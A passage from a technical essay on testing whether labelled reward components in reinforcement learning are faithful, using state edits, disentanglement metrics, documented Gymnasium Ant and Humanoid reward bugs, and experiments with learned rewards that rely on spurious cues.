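where $\tilde{s}$ and $\tilde{s}'$ are the edited state and next state. This is generally not zero. Recall the robot that starts 2 centimetres from the wall and hits it, and the edit that moves the wall back so that the robot goes from 12 centimetres away to 7. Let $\Phi$ be ten times the gap in metres, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99. The shaping term is −0.2 before the edit and −0.507 after it. A "collision" component that includes this term rises from −1.2 to −0.507, a change of 0.69 instead of 1.

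Strictly speaking, the label is then unfaithful, since the component also responds to distance. But the shaping lowers the "collision" value of both actions by the same $\Phi(s)$, so a chart that compares two actions by their value components doesn't change. The cleanest fix is to give the shaping term its own component and label. If the designer keeps it in "collision", the reference should include it too, and the label should mention distance.

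### Testing without a reference

For some labels, nobody can write a trusted reference. Suppose the delivery robot has a learned component called "discomfort", trained on warehouse workers' ratings of how uneasy the robot made them. No formula gives the right output, but we can still test for expected zero change, because repainting a distant shelf should leave the output unchanged, and for expected sign, because driving faster towards somebody should not make the penalty smaller. In the worked example, a zero-change test on edit C would have been enough to find the fault in "collision".

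Zero tests work best on nuisance factors, which should affect no component. A zero test based on the easy but wrong assumption that an obstacle doesn't affect "energy" would have failed a good component. Sign tests are less likely to fail a good component, but they are very lenient. A "collision" component that fell by only 0.01 in a crash would pass.

We can also require a component to respond more strongly to a relevant edit than to an irrelevant one. *ISAAC* (2026) uses this comparison to audit networks that predict how drugs interact with their targets. It perturbs a structurally relevant part and an irrelevant part of the same input, using the same kind of edit at the same strength, and computes a score for each input from the two sets of responses. Matching the strength prevents an irrelevant edit from looking important just because it is large. This is hard to do in a warehouse, where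 a change of colour and a force of 5 newtons have no common scale. A relative comparison can also pass a faulty component. Our "collision" component responds to colour, but it would pass because it responds twice as strongly to contact.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, combine many such expectations into one number, the test-based measurement exclusivity score (T-MEX). Their subject is learned representations, which are sets of numbers that a network computes to summarise an input. They write down a matrix $V$ with a 1 wherever a number should depend on a factor and a 0 elsewhere. They fill a second matrix $\widehat{W}$ with the results of statistical tests for each dependence, holding the other factors constant, and count the disagreements:

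$$\text{T-MEX}(V,\widehat{W}) = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\big(V_{ij} \neq \widehat{W}_{ij}\big)$$

In $V$, the "collision" row would be (1, 0, 0) and the "energy" row would be (1, 1, 0), so $V$ allows for an obstacle's effect on energy. If the tests detect every non-zero response in our table, the score is 2, with both disagreements in the "collision" row.

Even a perfect set of components would not always score 0, because statistical tests can be wrong. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected score of a perfect set is at most $\alpha$ times the number of zeros in $V$ plus $(1-\beta)$ times the number of ones, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate of each test and $\beta$ is its chance of detecting a real dependence. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the limit for our six entries is 0.45, so a score of 2 is bad. But T-MEX weights the responses of −0.1 and −0.9 equally, and it would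 not detect a component that responded to the right factor with the wrong sign.

### Changes that cancel and edits that interact

An average can be zero even though every single output changed. Suppose the boxes in half of the base states are red and the rest are grey, and edit C swaps the colours. A component that merely detects red boxes goes from −1 to 0 in half of the cases and from 0 to −1 in the other half, so its mean response is exactly 0. We can avoid this by making every edit go in one direction, for example from grey to red. It is also worth computing the error for each base state before averaging:

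$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\Delta_{ijn} - \Delta^{*}_{ijn}\big|$$

where $\Delta_{ijn}$ is the change in component $i$ when we apply edit $j$ to base transition $n$, and $\Delta^{*}_{ijn}$ is the reference's change. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel in this sum. Random noise can't cancel either, so if the component's output is noisy, the tester should also evaluate each unedited transition twice and report how much the outputs differ without any edit.

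Changing one factor at a time can also miss faults. Consider a component that outputs −1 only when the robot hits something red, and suppose the box is red in all the base states. If we put the robot in contact with the box, the output correctly drops to −1. If we repaint the box grey without touching it, the output correctly stays at 0. The fault appears only when we make both edits, because the robot has then hit a grey box and the output is still 0.

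The interaction between edits A and C measures this:

$$I_i(A,C) = \Delta_i(A \text{ and } C) - \Delta_i(A) - \Delta_i(C)$$

The interaction is 0 − (−1) − 0 = +1 for this component and 0 for the reference. A correct component can also have a nonzero interaction. If torque is 2 and wheel speed is 3, the energy reward is −6. Doubling the torque at the same speed lowers the reward by 6, blocking the wheels raises it by 6, and doing both also raises it by 6, so the interaction is 6 − (−6) − 6 = +6. Interactions therefore also need to be compared with the reference.

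The expected response to a single edit isn't enough to show that a label is faithful, because the edit may have worked through a different pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted extra pathways in language models and then edited the models' internal states. For some edits, removing a planted pathway flipped the expected answer, which showed that the edit had worked only through that pathway. Checking how unusual the edited state looked did not reliably identify these cases. Blocking the suspected pathway and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better. Repainting the box does the same for a reward component by removing colour as a possible route to the right output.

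Testing every combination of edits is rarely practical, because twelve edits make 4,096 combinations, of which only 66 are pairs. A sensible compromise is to test all pairs that include the named factor and a random sample of larger combinations.

### Which base states, and how many

Every entry in the response matrix is an average over base states, so a poor choice of states can hide a fault. If the box is close enough to affect a red-object detector in only a tenth of the base states, the mean response to repainting it will be a tenth of the mean in those states alone. Adding contact to a robot that is already in collision changes nothing, so such states make a good "collision" component look unresponsive. It helps to choose base states separately for each edit, keep those where the edit can matter, and report results by group, such as near and far or moving and parked. The edit must also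 be possible in those states without becoming a fat-hand intervention. States from recorded data and states that a trained policy reaches can give different matrices, so it is worth repeating the measurement during training.

Confidence intervals are easy to compute if the base states are independent. Suppose the −0.1 in the "collision" row comes from a change of −2 in 5% of the states and no change in the rest. With 100 independent states, the 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect is probably real. But if the 100 states are ten near-identical frames from each of ten episodes, we have only about ten independent observations, and the interval runs from about −0.37 to +0.17. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing whole episodes at random with replacement, recomputing the matrix, and repeating this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

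When the expected response is zero, failing to find an effect is not enough to confirm it. If the component's output changes in none of 100 independent states, it could still change in up to about 3% of all such states. The tester should set the largest tolerable response in advance, for example 0.1, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. For hand-written code, one unexpected change shows that the code responds to the factor, without any need for statistics.

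Large matrices also produce false alarms. With 8 components and 12 edits, there are 96 entries. If all the true responses were zero, tests at the 5% level would still flag about five of them. Yao and colleagues recommend the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

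Retraining a learned component from a different random seed may also change the matrix. One network is enough to test whether that network's labels are faithful, but we need networks from several seeds to recommend the training method. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports both bootstrap intervals and the spread over seeds.

### The interventional robustness score

The closest precedent for off-target measurement comes from research on disentangled representations, in which each number should capture one factor of an image, such as an object's size or position. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) holds the factors of interest fixed, changes the others, and measures the largest resulting shift in the representation.

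Let $Z$ be one number in the representation, $G_I$ the factors that it should capture, and $G_J$ the factors that it should ignore. The notation $do(G \leftarrow g)$ means that somebody sets the factor to $g$ instead of merely observing it there. The post-interventional disagreement is the distance $d$ between two averages:

$$\text{PIDA}(g_I, g_J) = d\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid do(G_I \leftarrow g_I)\big],\ \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid do(G_I \leftarrow g_I,\, G_J \leftarrow g_J)\big]\Big)$$

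Suter and colleagues take the largest disagreement over all values of $g_J$ (MPIDA), and then average it over the values of $g_I$ (EMPIDA). The interventional robustness score divides this by the largest deviation from the mean when no factor is fixed:

$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{EMPIDA}(I, J)}{\text{EMPIDA}(\emptyset, \text{all factors})}$$

A score of 1 means the other factors make no difference, and a score of 0 means there is no robustness.

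We can calculate the score for the four walls described earlier, which are either solid or passable and either red or grey. A true collision detector scores 1 because colour doesn't change its output once collision is fixed. The red-wall detector's output averages −0.5 with collision fixed, and colour can move it 0.5 from that average. The largest deviation with nothing fixed is also 0.5, so the red-wall detector scores 0.

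However, Suter and colleagues calculate the score for every factor, without starting from a label, and assign the number to the factor with the highest score. The red-wall detector would therefore get a perfect score of 1, because it would be scored as a detector of red walls. To test a label, we have to fix the factor in advance.

Unlike a response matrix with single edits, the score uses the worst case, so opposite changes can't cancel, and varies all the other factors together, so it can detect interactions. In tests on simple images of shapes, one learned number followed the size of the shape almost linearly on average. It ranked in the top 18% of 50 learned numbers on a measure based on predicting the factors, and in the top 33% on one based on mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another). But it ranked in the bottom 4% for interventional robustness, because changing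 the shape's position or orientation could also change it considerably. The measures also disagreed about whole methods, as the one with the highest robustness score of the five, 0.72, came last on the prediction-based measure.

The main weakness, as we saw with "energy", is that Suter and colleagues assume that the factors do not cause each other and that each number should ideally ignore every factor but its own. Suppose torque is 2 or 4, and wheel speed is 3 on a clear floor or 0 against an obstacle. If all four combinations are equally likely, a perfect "energy" component gets a robustness score of only 0.4 for torque. The score allows groups of factors, so one could group the obstacle with torque, but the score would then no longer check whether each factor affects the component as much as it should.

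Other researchers have run into the same problem. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, left the score out of their tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated water flow. Moving the pendulum also moves its shadow, so a representation that captured the physics would score lower. They did use the score on images of objects whose properties were correlated but did not cause each other. This supports using a reference matrix for rewards, because most interesting factors in a robot simulator affect one another. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) still includes the score among the four measures in its main ranking.

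An older measure, DCI disentanglement, is close in form to the off-target share. As *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) defines it, one first fits models that predict each factor from the representation, and records how much each number contributes. Each row of contributions is then scaled to sum to 1, and its score is

$$D_k = 1 - \frac{H(\tilde{R}_k)}{\log P}$$

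where $H$ is the entropy of the scaled row $\tilde{R}_k$ (which is high when the contributions are spread out) and $P$ is the number of factors. Applying the formula to the absolute values in our table gives 0.30 for "collision" and 0.46 for "energy", but a perfect "energy" component would get only 0.50. The measure also ignores labels, so a "collision" component that responded only to colour would score 1. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) compares DCI, T-MEX and other measures of learned representations against four desirable properties and finds that no single measure has all four.

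### Cause and isolation scores in language models

Researchers who study language models measure intended and unintended effects separately. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests methods for locating a concept inside a model. Suppose a method identifies a part of the model's internal state as storing a city's country. The tester runs the model on a prompt about Paris and overwrites that part with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. This resembles editing a simulator's state only in its logic, because the edit changes the model's internal numbers.

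Let $A$ be the attribute to change, $E$ the original city and $E'$ the city that supplies the new value. Let $\hat{y}(x_B)$ be the edited model's answer to a prompt about attribute $B$ of city $E$, and let $B_E$ be the correct value of that attribute. With $k$ attributes in all, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat{y}(x_A) = A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr\big[\hat{y}(x_B) = B_{E}\big]$$

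$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Cause corresponds to the on-target response, and isolation (Iso) corresponds to the absence of off-target sensitivity. Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on the model Llama2-7B. The best method, which they trained for both goals, scored 60.1% on entities held out of training. Overwriting the entire internal state at the chosen place scored 40.5%.

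It is better to report the cause and isolation scores side by side than to average them. An edit that did nothing would score near 0 on cause and near 1 on isolation, for an average of about 50%, and four of the eight methods scored below that on unseen entities. A reward component stuck at zero would also average about 50%.

Isolation is also hard to score when attributes are linked. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, but the isolation score counts "Europe" as the right answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a country determines a continent, and they found pairs, such as country and language, that none of the five methods trained with labels could separate. In one entry of their heat maps, which resemble a response matrix, editing the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Without a reference for what should happen to the time zone, we can't say how many of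 those changes are errors.

Later benchmarks have kept the basic idea. *SAEBench* (2025) averages cause and isolation scores to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *AbsTopK* (2025) also uses targeted probe perturbation, which removes the features associated with one class of text and records the change in accuracy of a separate classifier for each class. This produces a matrix much like ours. *MIB* (2025) scores the RAVEL task by how often the edited model gives the expected answer. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows a version of that protocol in which half of the test pairs contain questions about the edited attribute.

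The latter work also describes a measure for another task, in which a language model has to identify the indirect object of a sentence. A simple model of the task specifies how strongly the edited language model should prefer one answer to another, and the score is the squared difference between that and its actual preference. This measure is the closest of these to a comparison with a reference component, because it counts an effect that is too large as an error, as well as one that is too small.

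Effects that are too large are common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines methods that learn which part of a language model's state to overwrite. Overwriting the learned part often changes the answer more than overwriting the whole state does, and on one benchmark a popular method's scores were typically two to three times the whole-state effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts shift the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed the training objective to target the whole-state effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. They also point out that scores based on how often the answer flips can hide the excess, because a flip counts the same however large the effect.

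The off-target share has a similar flaw. If our faulty "collision" component responded to contact with −3.0 instead of −1.8, its off-target share would fall from 0.36 to 0.25, which is better than the "energy" component's. But its on-target error would rise from 0.2 to 1.0, and it would respond to colour as much as before.

No published study appears to report such a matrix for the named components of a reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) come fairly close in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks to find the parts of an Atari game's state that determine each reward component. In Gopher, for example, the player earns one reward for hitting a gopher and another for filling its holes. They measured how often the agent would choose the same action from the selected parts as from the full state, how small those parts were, and how much the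 parts for different components overlapped. The first measure, which was 84.6% in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms. Pac-Man for the method that learned from rewards, concerns the policy's decisions rather than the labels. The overlap is hard to interpret, partly because the paper describes higher scores as better in one place and lower scores as better in another. Some overlap should also be expected, since both rewards in Gopher depend on where the player is standing. Lu and colleagues report that their method predicted rewards less accurately in Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards depend on each other because the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. A reference component could handle that case, because the rules of the game determine what each reward should be after any edit.

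## Faults found in hand-written reward terms

When a hand-written reward component gives a wrong output, a programmer can find the cause by reading the code. Some of the clearest cases come from Gymnasium, a library of standard reinforcement learning tasks that the Farama Foundation maintains. Its robot tasks run on the MuJoCo physics engine, and researchers have used them in "hundreds if not thousands of academic papers", according to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

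One of these tasks is Ant, in which a four-legged robot 75 centimetres tall learns to run in a fixed direction. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* documentation gives the reward as

$$R = \text{healthy reward} + \text{forward reward} - \text{control cost} - \text{contact cost}$$

By default, the healthy reward is 1 on each step that the robot is healthy, and the forward reward is its speed in metres per second. The control cost is half the sum of the squares of the eight motor torques. The contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces and torques on the robot's body parts, with each number clipped to between −1 and 1 before squaring. Gymnasium writes the separate terms to a log called *info*, where anyone drawing a bar chart would probably get the numbers. Humanoid, a task with a two-legged robot, has the same four terms with different weights.

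### A contact cost that stayed at zero

In the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user reported that the 84 contact force values among the 111 numbers in the ant's observation were always 0. The user reasoned that some should be non-zero because the ant stands on the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid and pointed out that it also changed the reward, because the contact cost uses the same values.

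The zeros appeared with MuJoCo 2.0, which seems to have stopped calculating these forces by default. The reward code squared and summed an array of zeros without raising an error, so the line that computes the penalty could be correct and still return 0 on every step.

The maintainers first decided to stay with the older MuJoCo, but the fault persisted. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (February 2022), the user JamesKCS reported that all 84 contact-force values stayed at zero through 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1.0. With MuJoCo 1.5, the forces reached the clipping limits in both directions within a million steps.

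Version 4 of Ant calculates the contact forces correctly but leaves them out of the reward unless the user asks for them. For version 4 of Humanoid, according to a note in the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, a bug makes the contact cost always 0, but the version history lists the term as removed. Either way, contact did not reduce the reward. Version 5 includes the term in both tasks.

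A contact cost can also be 0 because its input is a placeholder. A GitHub user found that a version of these tasks rebuilt for another physics engine, PyBullet, filled the contact array with zeros, beside a reminder to find the real values. Any contact cost computed from that array would be 0.

Nobody noticed the fault from the total reward because the contact cost is so small. The ant has 13 body parts with 6 numbers each, and each squared number is at most 1 after clipping, so the cost is at most 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step, compared with a healthy reward of 1. Contributors to the first thread also argued that comparisons between algorithms remain fair if they all ran on the same version, though one worried that the ranking might change under another version. Even if the comparisons were fair, an explanation of the ant's behaviour that cited its contact cost would have been wrong.

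The name is somewhat misleading even when the forces are correct. The documentation says the term penalizes contact forces that are too large. But the ant weighs 0.91 kilograms, so when it stands still each foot carries about 2.2 newtons, more than twice the clipping limit. A hard landing can't raise that foot's upward-force entry any further, so it can raise the penalty only through entries still below their limits, such as the sideways force. We could check this by dropping the ant from two heights and comparing the penalties.

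### A bonus for unhealthy robots

The ant counts as healthy if every number in its state is finite and its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. Before version 5, Ant and Humanoid gave the healthy reward on every step, whether or not the robot was healthy. The Farama Foundation's notes describe this behaviour but not the line of code that caused it.

By default, an episode ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so each episode could contain at most one undeserved bonus, on the step in which the robot fell. That bonus was worth 1 in Ant and 5 in Humanoid. The Farama Foundation nevertheless reports that robots have learned faster since the correction. Users can let episodes continue after a fall, and the old code may have treated that setting differently, so a tester should try both settings.

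The corrected term follows its written definition, but that definition differs from what most people mean by "healthy". An ant lying on its back with its torso 0.3 metres up counts as healthy, while one that jumps above 1 metre does not. Someone who sees only a bar labelled "healthy" can't tell that the term works this way.

### Correct numbers under the wrong names

Before version 5, Ant had a separate fault in its log, where the entry for the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead. This would not affect an algorithm that trains on the total reward, because it never reads the entry, but a chart drawn from the log would show the contact cost under the name "control". In at least one MuJoCo task, the logged control cost also lacked its weight, so its scale was wrong. The position in Ant's log was also one physics step out of date, which matters to a tester who moves the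 robot and then reads the log to confirm the edit.

The table gives one edit for each of the three main faults. The responses are for Ant with its default weights.

| Term | Affected versions | Edit | Correct response | Faulty response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact cost | Ant and Humanoid up to version 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 or later; Humanoid version 4 | lower the ant from mid-air until it stands on the floor | rises from 0, to at most 0.039 | stays at 0 |
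| Healthy reward | Ant and Humanoid before version 5 | raise the torso from 0.75 to 1.5 metres | falls from 1 to 0 | stays at 1 |
| Logged control reward | Ant before version 5, in some cases | in mid-air, raise all eight torques from 0.5 to 1 | falls from −1 to −4 | stays at 0, the contact cost |

The second edit lifts the ant because pushing it below 0.2 metres could force its body into the floor. One step lasts 0.05 seconds, so an ant that starts at rest falls only about a centimetre and is still too high when the code computes the reward. Its feet also leave the floor, so the contact cost should change too.

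A label can also be incomplete by design. The Farama Foundation's *mo ant*, a version of Ant for algorithms that handle several objectives, has reward components for x-velocity, y-velocity and control cost, and adds the healthy reward and the contact cost to each. With the usual healthy reward of 1, an ant standing still would get an "x-velocity" reward of nearly 1. The documentation mentions this, but someone who read only the component's name would be misled.

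Three of Ant's four terms have therefore had a fault in their value or their logged name. We can't calculate a failure rate for hand-written labels from this, because Ant is in this section for its reported faults and the reports contain no count of the terms that somebody checked and found correct. People reported Ant's faults because thousands of people use it and a block of 84 zeros looks odd. A private reward function with a few dozen users gets much less scrutiny, and people are less likely to notice a term that returns plausible numbers for the wrong reason than one that returns zeros. The old faults remain in version 4, which the Farama Foundation keeps available so that researchers can reproduce earlier results.

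### Faults found by looking at component values

Juozapaitis and colleagues found faults by training agents to forecast each reward component separately, in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, and looking for odd forecasts. An agent trained with HRA, which values each component as if it were the only one, stopped directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. This was because it forecast extra gold after every action except the one that collected the treasure and ended the episode. The "gold" forecast was calculated as if the agent would later fetch the gold. The world was small enough to compute the true values exactly. HRA's values were far off, while those of the two other methods were almost perfect.

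In Lunar Lander, HRA agents learned to crash. The bars showed that they rated doing nothing above firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided future penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Agents trained with the other two methods learned to land. For these agents, Juozapaitis and colleagues looked for the smallest set of favourable bars that outweighed all the unfavourable ones together. Near the landing pad, this set consisted of the shaping terms for velocity and distance from the pad, although one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there.

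They also found huge positive forecasts for components that can only be negative, such as the velocity penalty. They traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, Adam's changing step sizes can push a forecast slightly above zero. Training then bases later forecasts on that one, so the error grows.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's forecasts with the rewards the agent later received. In Lunar Lander, the "landing" forecasts were good until the spacecraft touched down, then went flat and stopped matching the rewards. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between, so the network couldn't predict how soon the reward would come. The researchers added an observation that measures the time since the spacecraft stopped moving, and the forecasts improved markedly.

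This was a fault in the observations, but it also shows that "landing" is an imprecise name. If landing means the moment the legs touch the pad, the component fails an on-target test because it stays at 0 on that transition. It passes only if landing also includes the wait.

The "crash" forecasts in their experiments also drifted above zero once the agent had learned to land. Forcing them to stay negative made them easier to interpret but did not change the agent's performance.

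MacGlashan and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much each component affects the agent's choice of action. They compare the direction in which the total value $Q$ would push the action with the direction in which it would push without component $i$. If all weights are 1, the influence of component $i$ simplifies to

$$I_i = \big\|\nabla_a Q - \nabla_a (Q - Q_i)\big\| = \big\|\nabla_a Q_i\big\|$$

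where $\nabla_a$ is the gradient with respect to the action. A component worth 1,000 whatever the agent does has no influence, because its value doesn't change with the action. Averaged over ten training runs of Lunar Lander, the shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence to the end. This agrees with what Juozapaitis and colleagues had found using different algorithms.

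The measure also helped with a two-legged robot that had to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot often learned to stand still. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1, the robot made more forward progress early on.

These diagnoses all assume that the labels are right. If a programmer had swapped the names of Lunar Lander's main-engine and side-engine penalties, the forecasts would still match the rewards, and both penalties would still be negative. Checking the signs would catch a swap of "crash" and "landing", since one is a penalty and the other a bonus, but only because the researchers knew from the code which sign to expect.

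The same checks would probably have missed the faults in Ant. A contact cost that is always 0 is easy to forecast and never has the wrong sign. Its influence would be close to 0, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that components with little influence may need more attention. But a working contact cost of at most 0.039 per step might have little influence too. Lowering the ant onto the floor distinguishes a broken cost from a working one in one step.

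### When a language model writes the reward

Programmers can now use a language model to write reward code, and the model usually names the terms too. These names describe what the terms were meant to compute, which may differ from what the code computes. The same tests apply to these terms as to hand-written ones.

Suppose we ask for an ant that moves smoothly, and the model writes a term called "smoothness" that equals minus the sum of the squared torques. We meant minus the sum of the squared changes in torque since the previous step. If all eight torques are 1 on both steps, the intended term is 0 and the model's term is −8. We edit the stored previous torques to −1 and leave the current ones alone. The intended term falls to −32, because each of the eight torques has changed by 2. The model's term stays at −8, so it measures effort instead of smoothness.

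A language model could write this test too, but it might repeat the same mistake. If it takes "smooth" to mean "gentle", it could test whether larger torques lower the reward, and the faulty term would pass. It is safer for a person to write down the factor and the expected outputs before seeing the code. The tests also have to run again whenever the model revises the reward, because a term can keep its name while its formula changes.

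## Experiments that feed edited inputs to learned rewards

A learned reward is a neural network, so nobody can find its faults by reading the code. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for faults by changing the network's inputs. Each of their networks output a single reward with no named components, but that reward still has an implied label, such as "goal reached", and we can ask whether the label is faithful.

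Michaud and colleagues trained each network to reproduce the true reward on transitions from an expert policy, which should be easier than inferring a reward from human judgements. The faults they found therefore can't be due to noisy or biased human data.

### A reward for having no goal in sight

In the simplest task, an agent walks to a goal block on an 11 × 11 grid. The goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner at the start of each episode. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The network receives pictures of the current and next states, and its output closely matched the true reward on ordinary transitions.

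Applying the true rule requires finding the goal in the first picture and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. A saliency map showed that the network mostly ignored the first picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in the second picture and 1 if not. The two rules agree on all the training data, because there is just one goal and it disappears from view only when the agent stands on it.

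They then built transitions by hand. Each pixel shows the contents of one square, so editing the picture amounts to editing the state.

| Edited transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| There is no goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| The agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | close to 0 |
| The agent reaches one of many goals | 1 | a large negative number |

The first two rows fit the guess, but the last row doesn't quite fit. A network that followed the guessed rule exactly would output 0 however many goals were left, but this network's output seems to keep falling as more goals come into view.

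### A failed edit test and a good policy

Michaud and colleagues next built an environment that always has goals in both corners. The learned reward was wrong almost everywhere in this environment. It was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet a policy trained on this learned reward earned almost exactly the same true return as one trained on the true reward.

The agent learned the right behaviour because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. This was partly luck, because if the network had followed the guessed rule exactly, both outputs would have been 0 and the agent would have had nothing to learn from.

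The researchers caution more generally that some large changes in a reward, such as multiplying it by a positive constant or adding potential-based shaping, don't affect which policy is best, while some small changes, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, affect it a great deal. A failed edit test therefore doesn't show by itself that the policy will behave badly.

Michaud and colleagues also describe a case in which the same flaw would reduce the agent's true return to 0. Suppose the environment contains an object that removes every goal when the agent reaches it. The learned reward is close to 1 when no goal is visible, so it would lead the agent to this object. They didn't build this environment, but they had already measured the learned reward's output with no goal present, so the prediction is fairly safe.

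The caution is about predicting behaviour. "Goal reached" is still a poor description of this network in all of these environments, including those where the policy does well. The caution does help us decide how urgent a fault is, because we can ask whether the agent is able to bring about the edited condition. The agent can't make both goals disappear when they are permanent, but it can with the goal-destroying object.

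### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games, where scoring gives a reward of 1. Saliency maps showed that the prediction depended mostly on the ball in Breakout but on the score display in Seaquest. (Atrey and colleagues had found that a displayed score was often salient to policies too.)

The difference comes from when each game updates the displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so the network can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without identifying them. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

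When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network still output 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. They then trained policies for 10 million steps with and without the score on screen. In every case, the learned rewards came from networks trained with the score visible.

| Game | Score on screen? | Return when trained on the true reward | Return when trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
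|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | yes | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | no | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | yes | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | no | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The table has no error bars, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 712 to 540 in Seaquest was due to the fault. The return fell by more for the policy trained on the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display. It also fell in Breakout, where the network had never used the score. These drops may be due to chance differences between training runs, or to the policies themselves making some use of the display. Even without its main cue, the Seaquest reward trained a policy that was better than random.

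Michaud and colleagues recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games. They also warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because a fault that nobody thinks to test for will not show up.

### Training the components to stay apart

One response to such faults is to limit each component from the start to the part of the state it needs. Causal state distillation, which Lu and colleagues tried on Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man, aims to do this.

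An encoder $\psi$ turns the state into a set of features. For each component $i$, a second network, the masker $m^i$, gives every feature a weight, and the method multiplies the two:

$$\bar{\alpha}^i = m^i(s) * \psi(s)$$

A weight of 0 hides a feature from the component. Training then pushes the masked features $\bar{\alpha}^i$ towards three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** the masked features and the action contain enough information to predict component $i$.
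- **Sparsity:** each mask lets through as little as possible. In practice, this means a penalty on the total weight, $\sum_i |m^i(s)|$.
- **Orthogonality:** the features behind one mask say little about the features behind another. Training lowers their mutual information, $\sum_{i \neq j} I(\bar{\alpha}^i; \bar{\alpha}^j)$.

Sufficiency alone would be useless, because a mask that lets everything through is perfectly sufficient.

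The method has two versions. Q-Mask receives the true value of every reward component and learns value components from the masked features. R-Mask receives only the total reward and must learn how to split it into components, and Lu and colleagues identified afterwards what each learned component represented.

They also tried to make the features ignore the score display. A Fourier transform splits an image into phase, which carries most of the layout, and amplitude, which carries low-level statistics. They blended the amplitude $A$ of a frame $s$ with that of a random frame $s'$ from which they had removed the score:

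$$\hat{A}(s) = (1-\lambda)A(s) + \lambda A(s')$$

They recombined the blended amplitude with the original phase and trained the encoder to give nearly the same features before and after the edit. The edit is rather imprecise, because the frame $s'$ differs from $s$ in more than the score, and the amplitude describes the whole image, so blending changes everything a little. The digits may also stay legible, because the phase hasn't changed. Blanking out the score display would isolate the score better.

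In Gopher, R-Mask produced one mask that followed the gopher and the player and another that covered the ground. In a state where the player earned both rewards, it predicted 0.827 for the gopher and 0.199 for the hole, against true values of 0.8 and 0.15. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and energy pills often looked alike. In that game, the masked features led to the same action as the full state 65.8% of the time with the sparsity and orthogonality penalties and 88.2% without them.

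Judging by eye, Lu and colleagues preferred R-Mask's masks in Gopher. They suspected that Q-Mask had linked its rewards to the displayed score, despite training meant to prevent this. They then tried both versions on a small task with a known answer. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid earns 2 for reaching a treasure and −2 for landing on a monster, and the state consists of the coordinates of all three. The "treasure" component needs the coordinates of the agent and the treasure but not those of the monster. Q-Mask did better on this task. Its masks differed from the ideal ones by 0.507 on average, compared with 1.913 for R-Mask, and Lu and colleagues count anything below 1 as good. R-Mask's "treasure" mask let the monster's coordinates through. The agents' performance would not have revealed this, as the average return was 2 with R-Mask and 1.97 with Q-Mask.

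The researchers print R-Mask's predictions for one state, in which the agent stands between the monster and the treasure:

| Move | "Treasure" (true value) | "Monster" (true value) | Sum (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto the treasure | 2.288 (2) | −0.290 (0) | 1.998 (2) |
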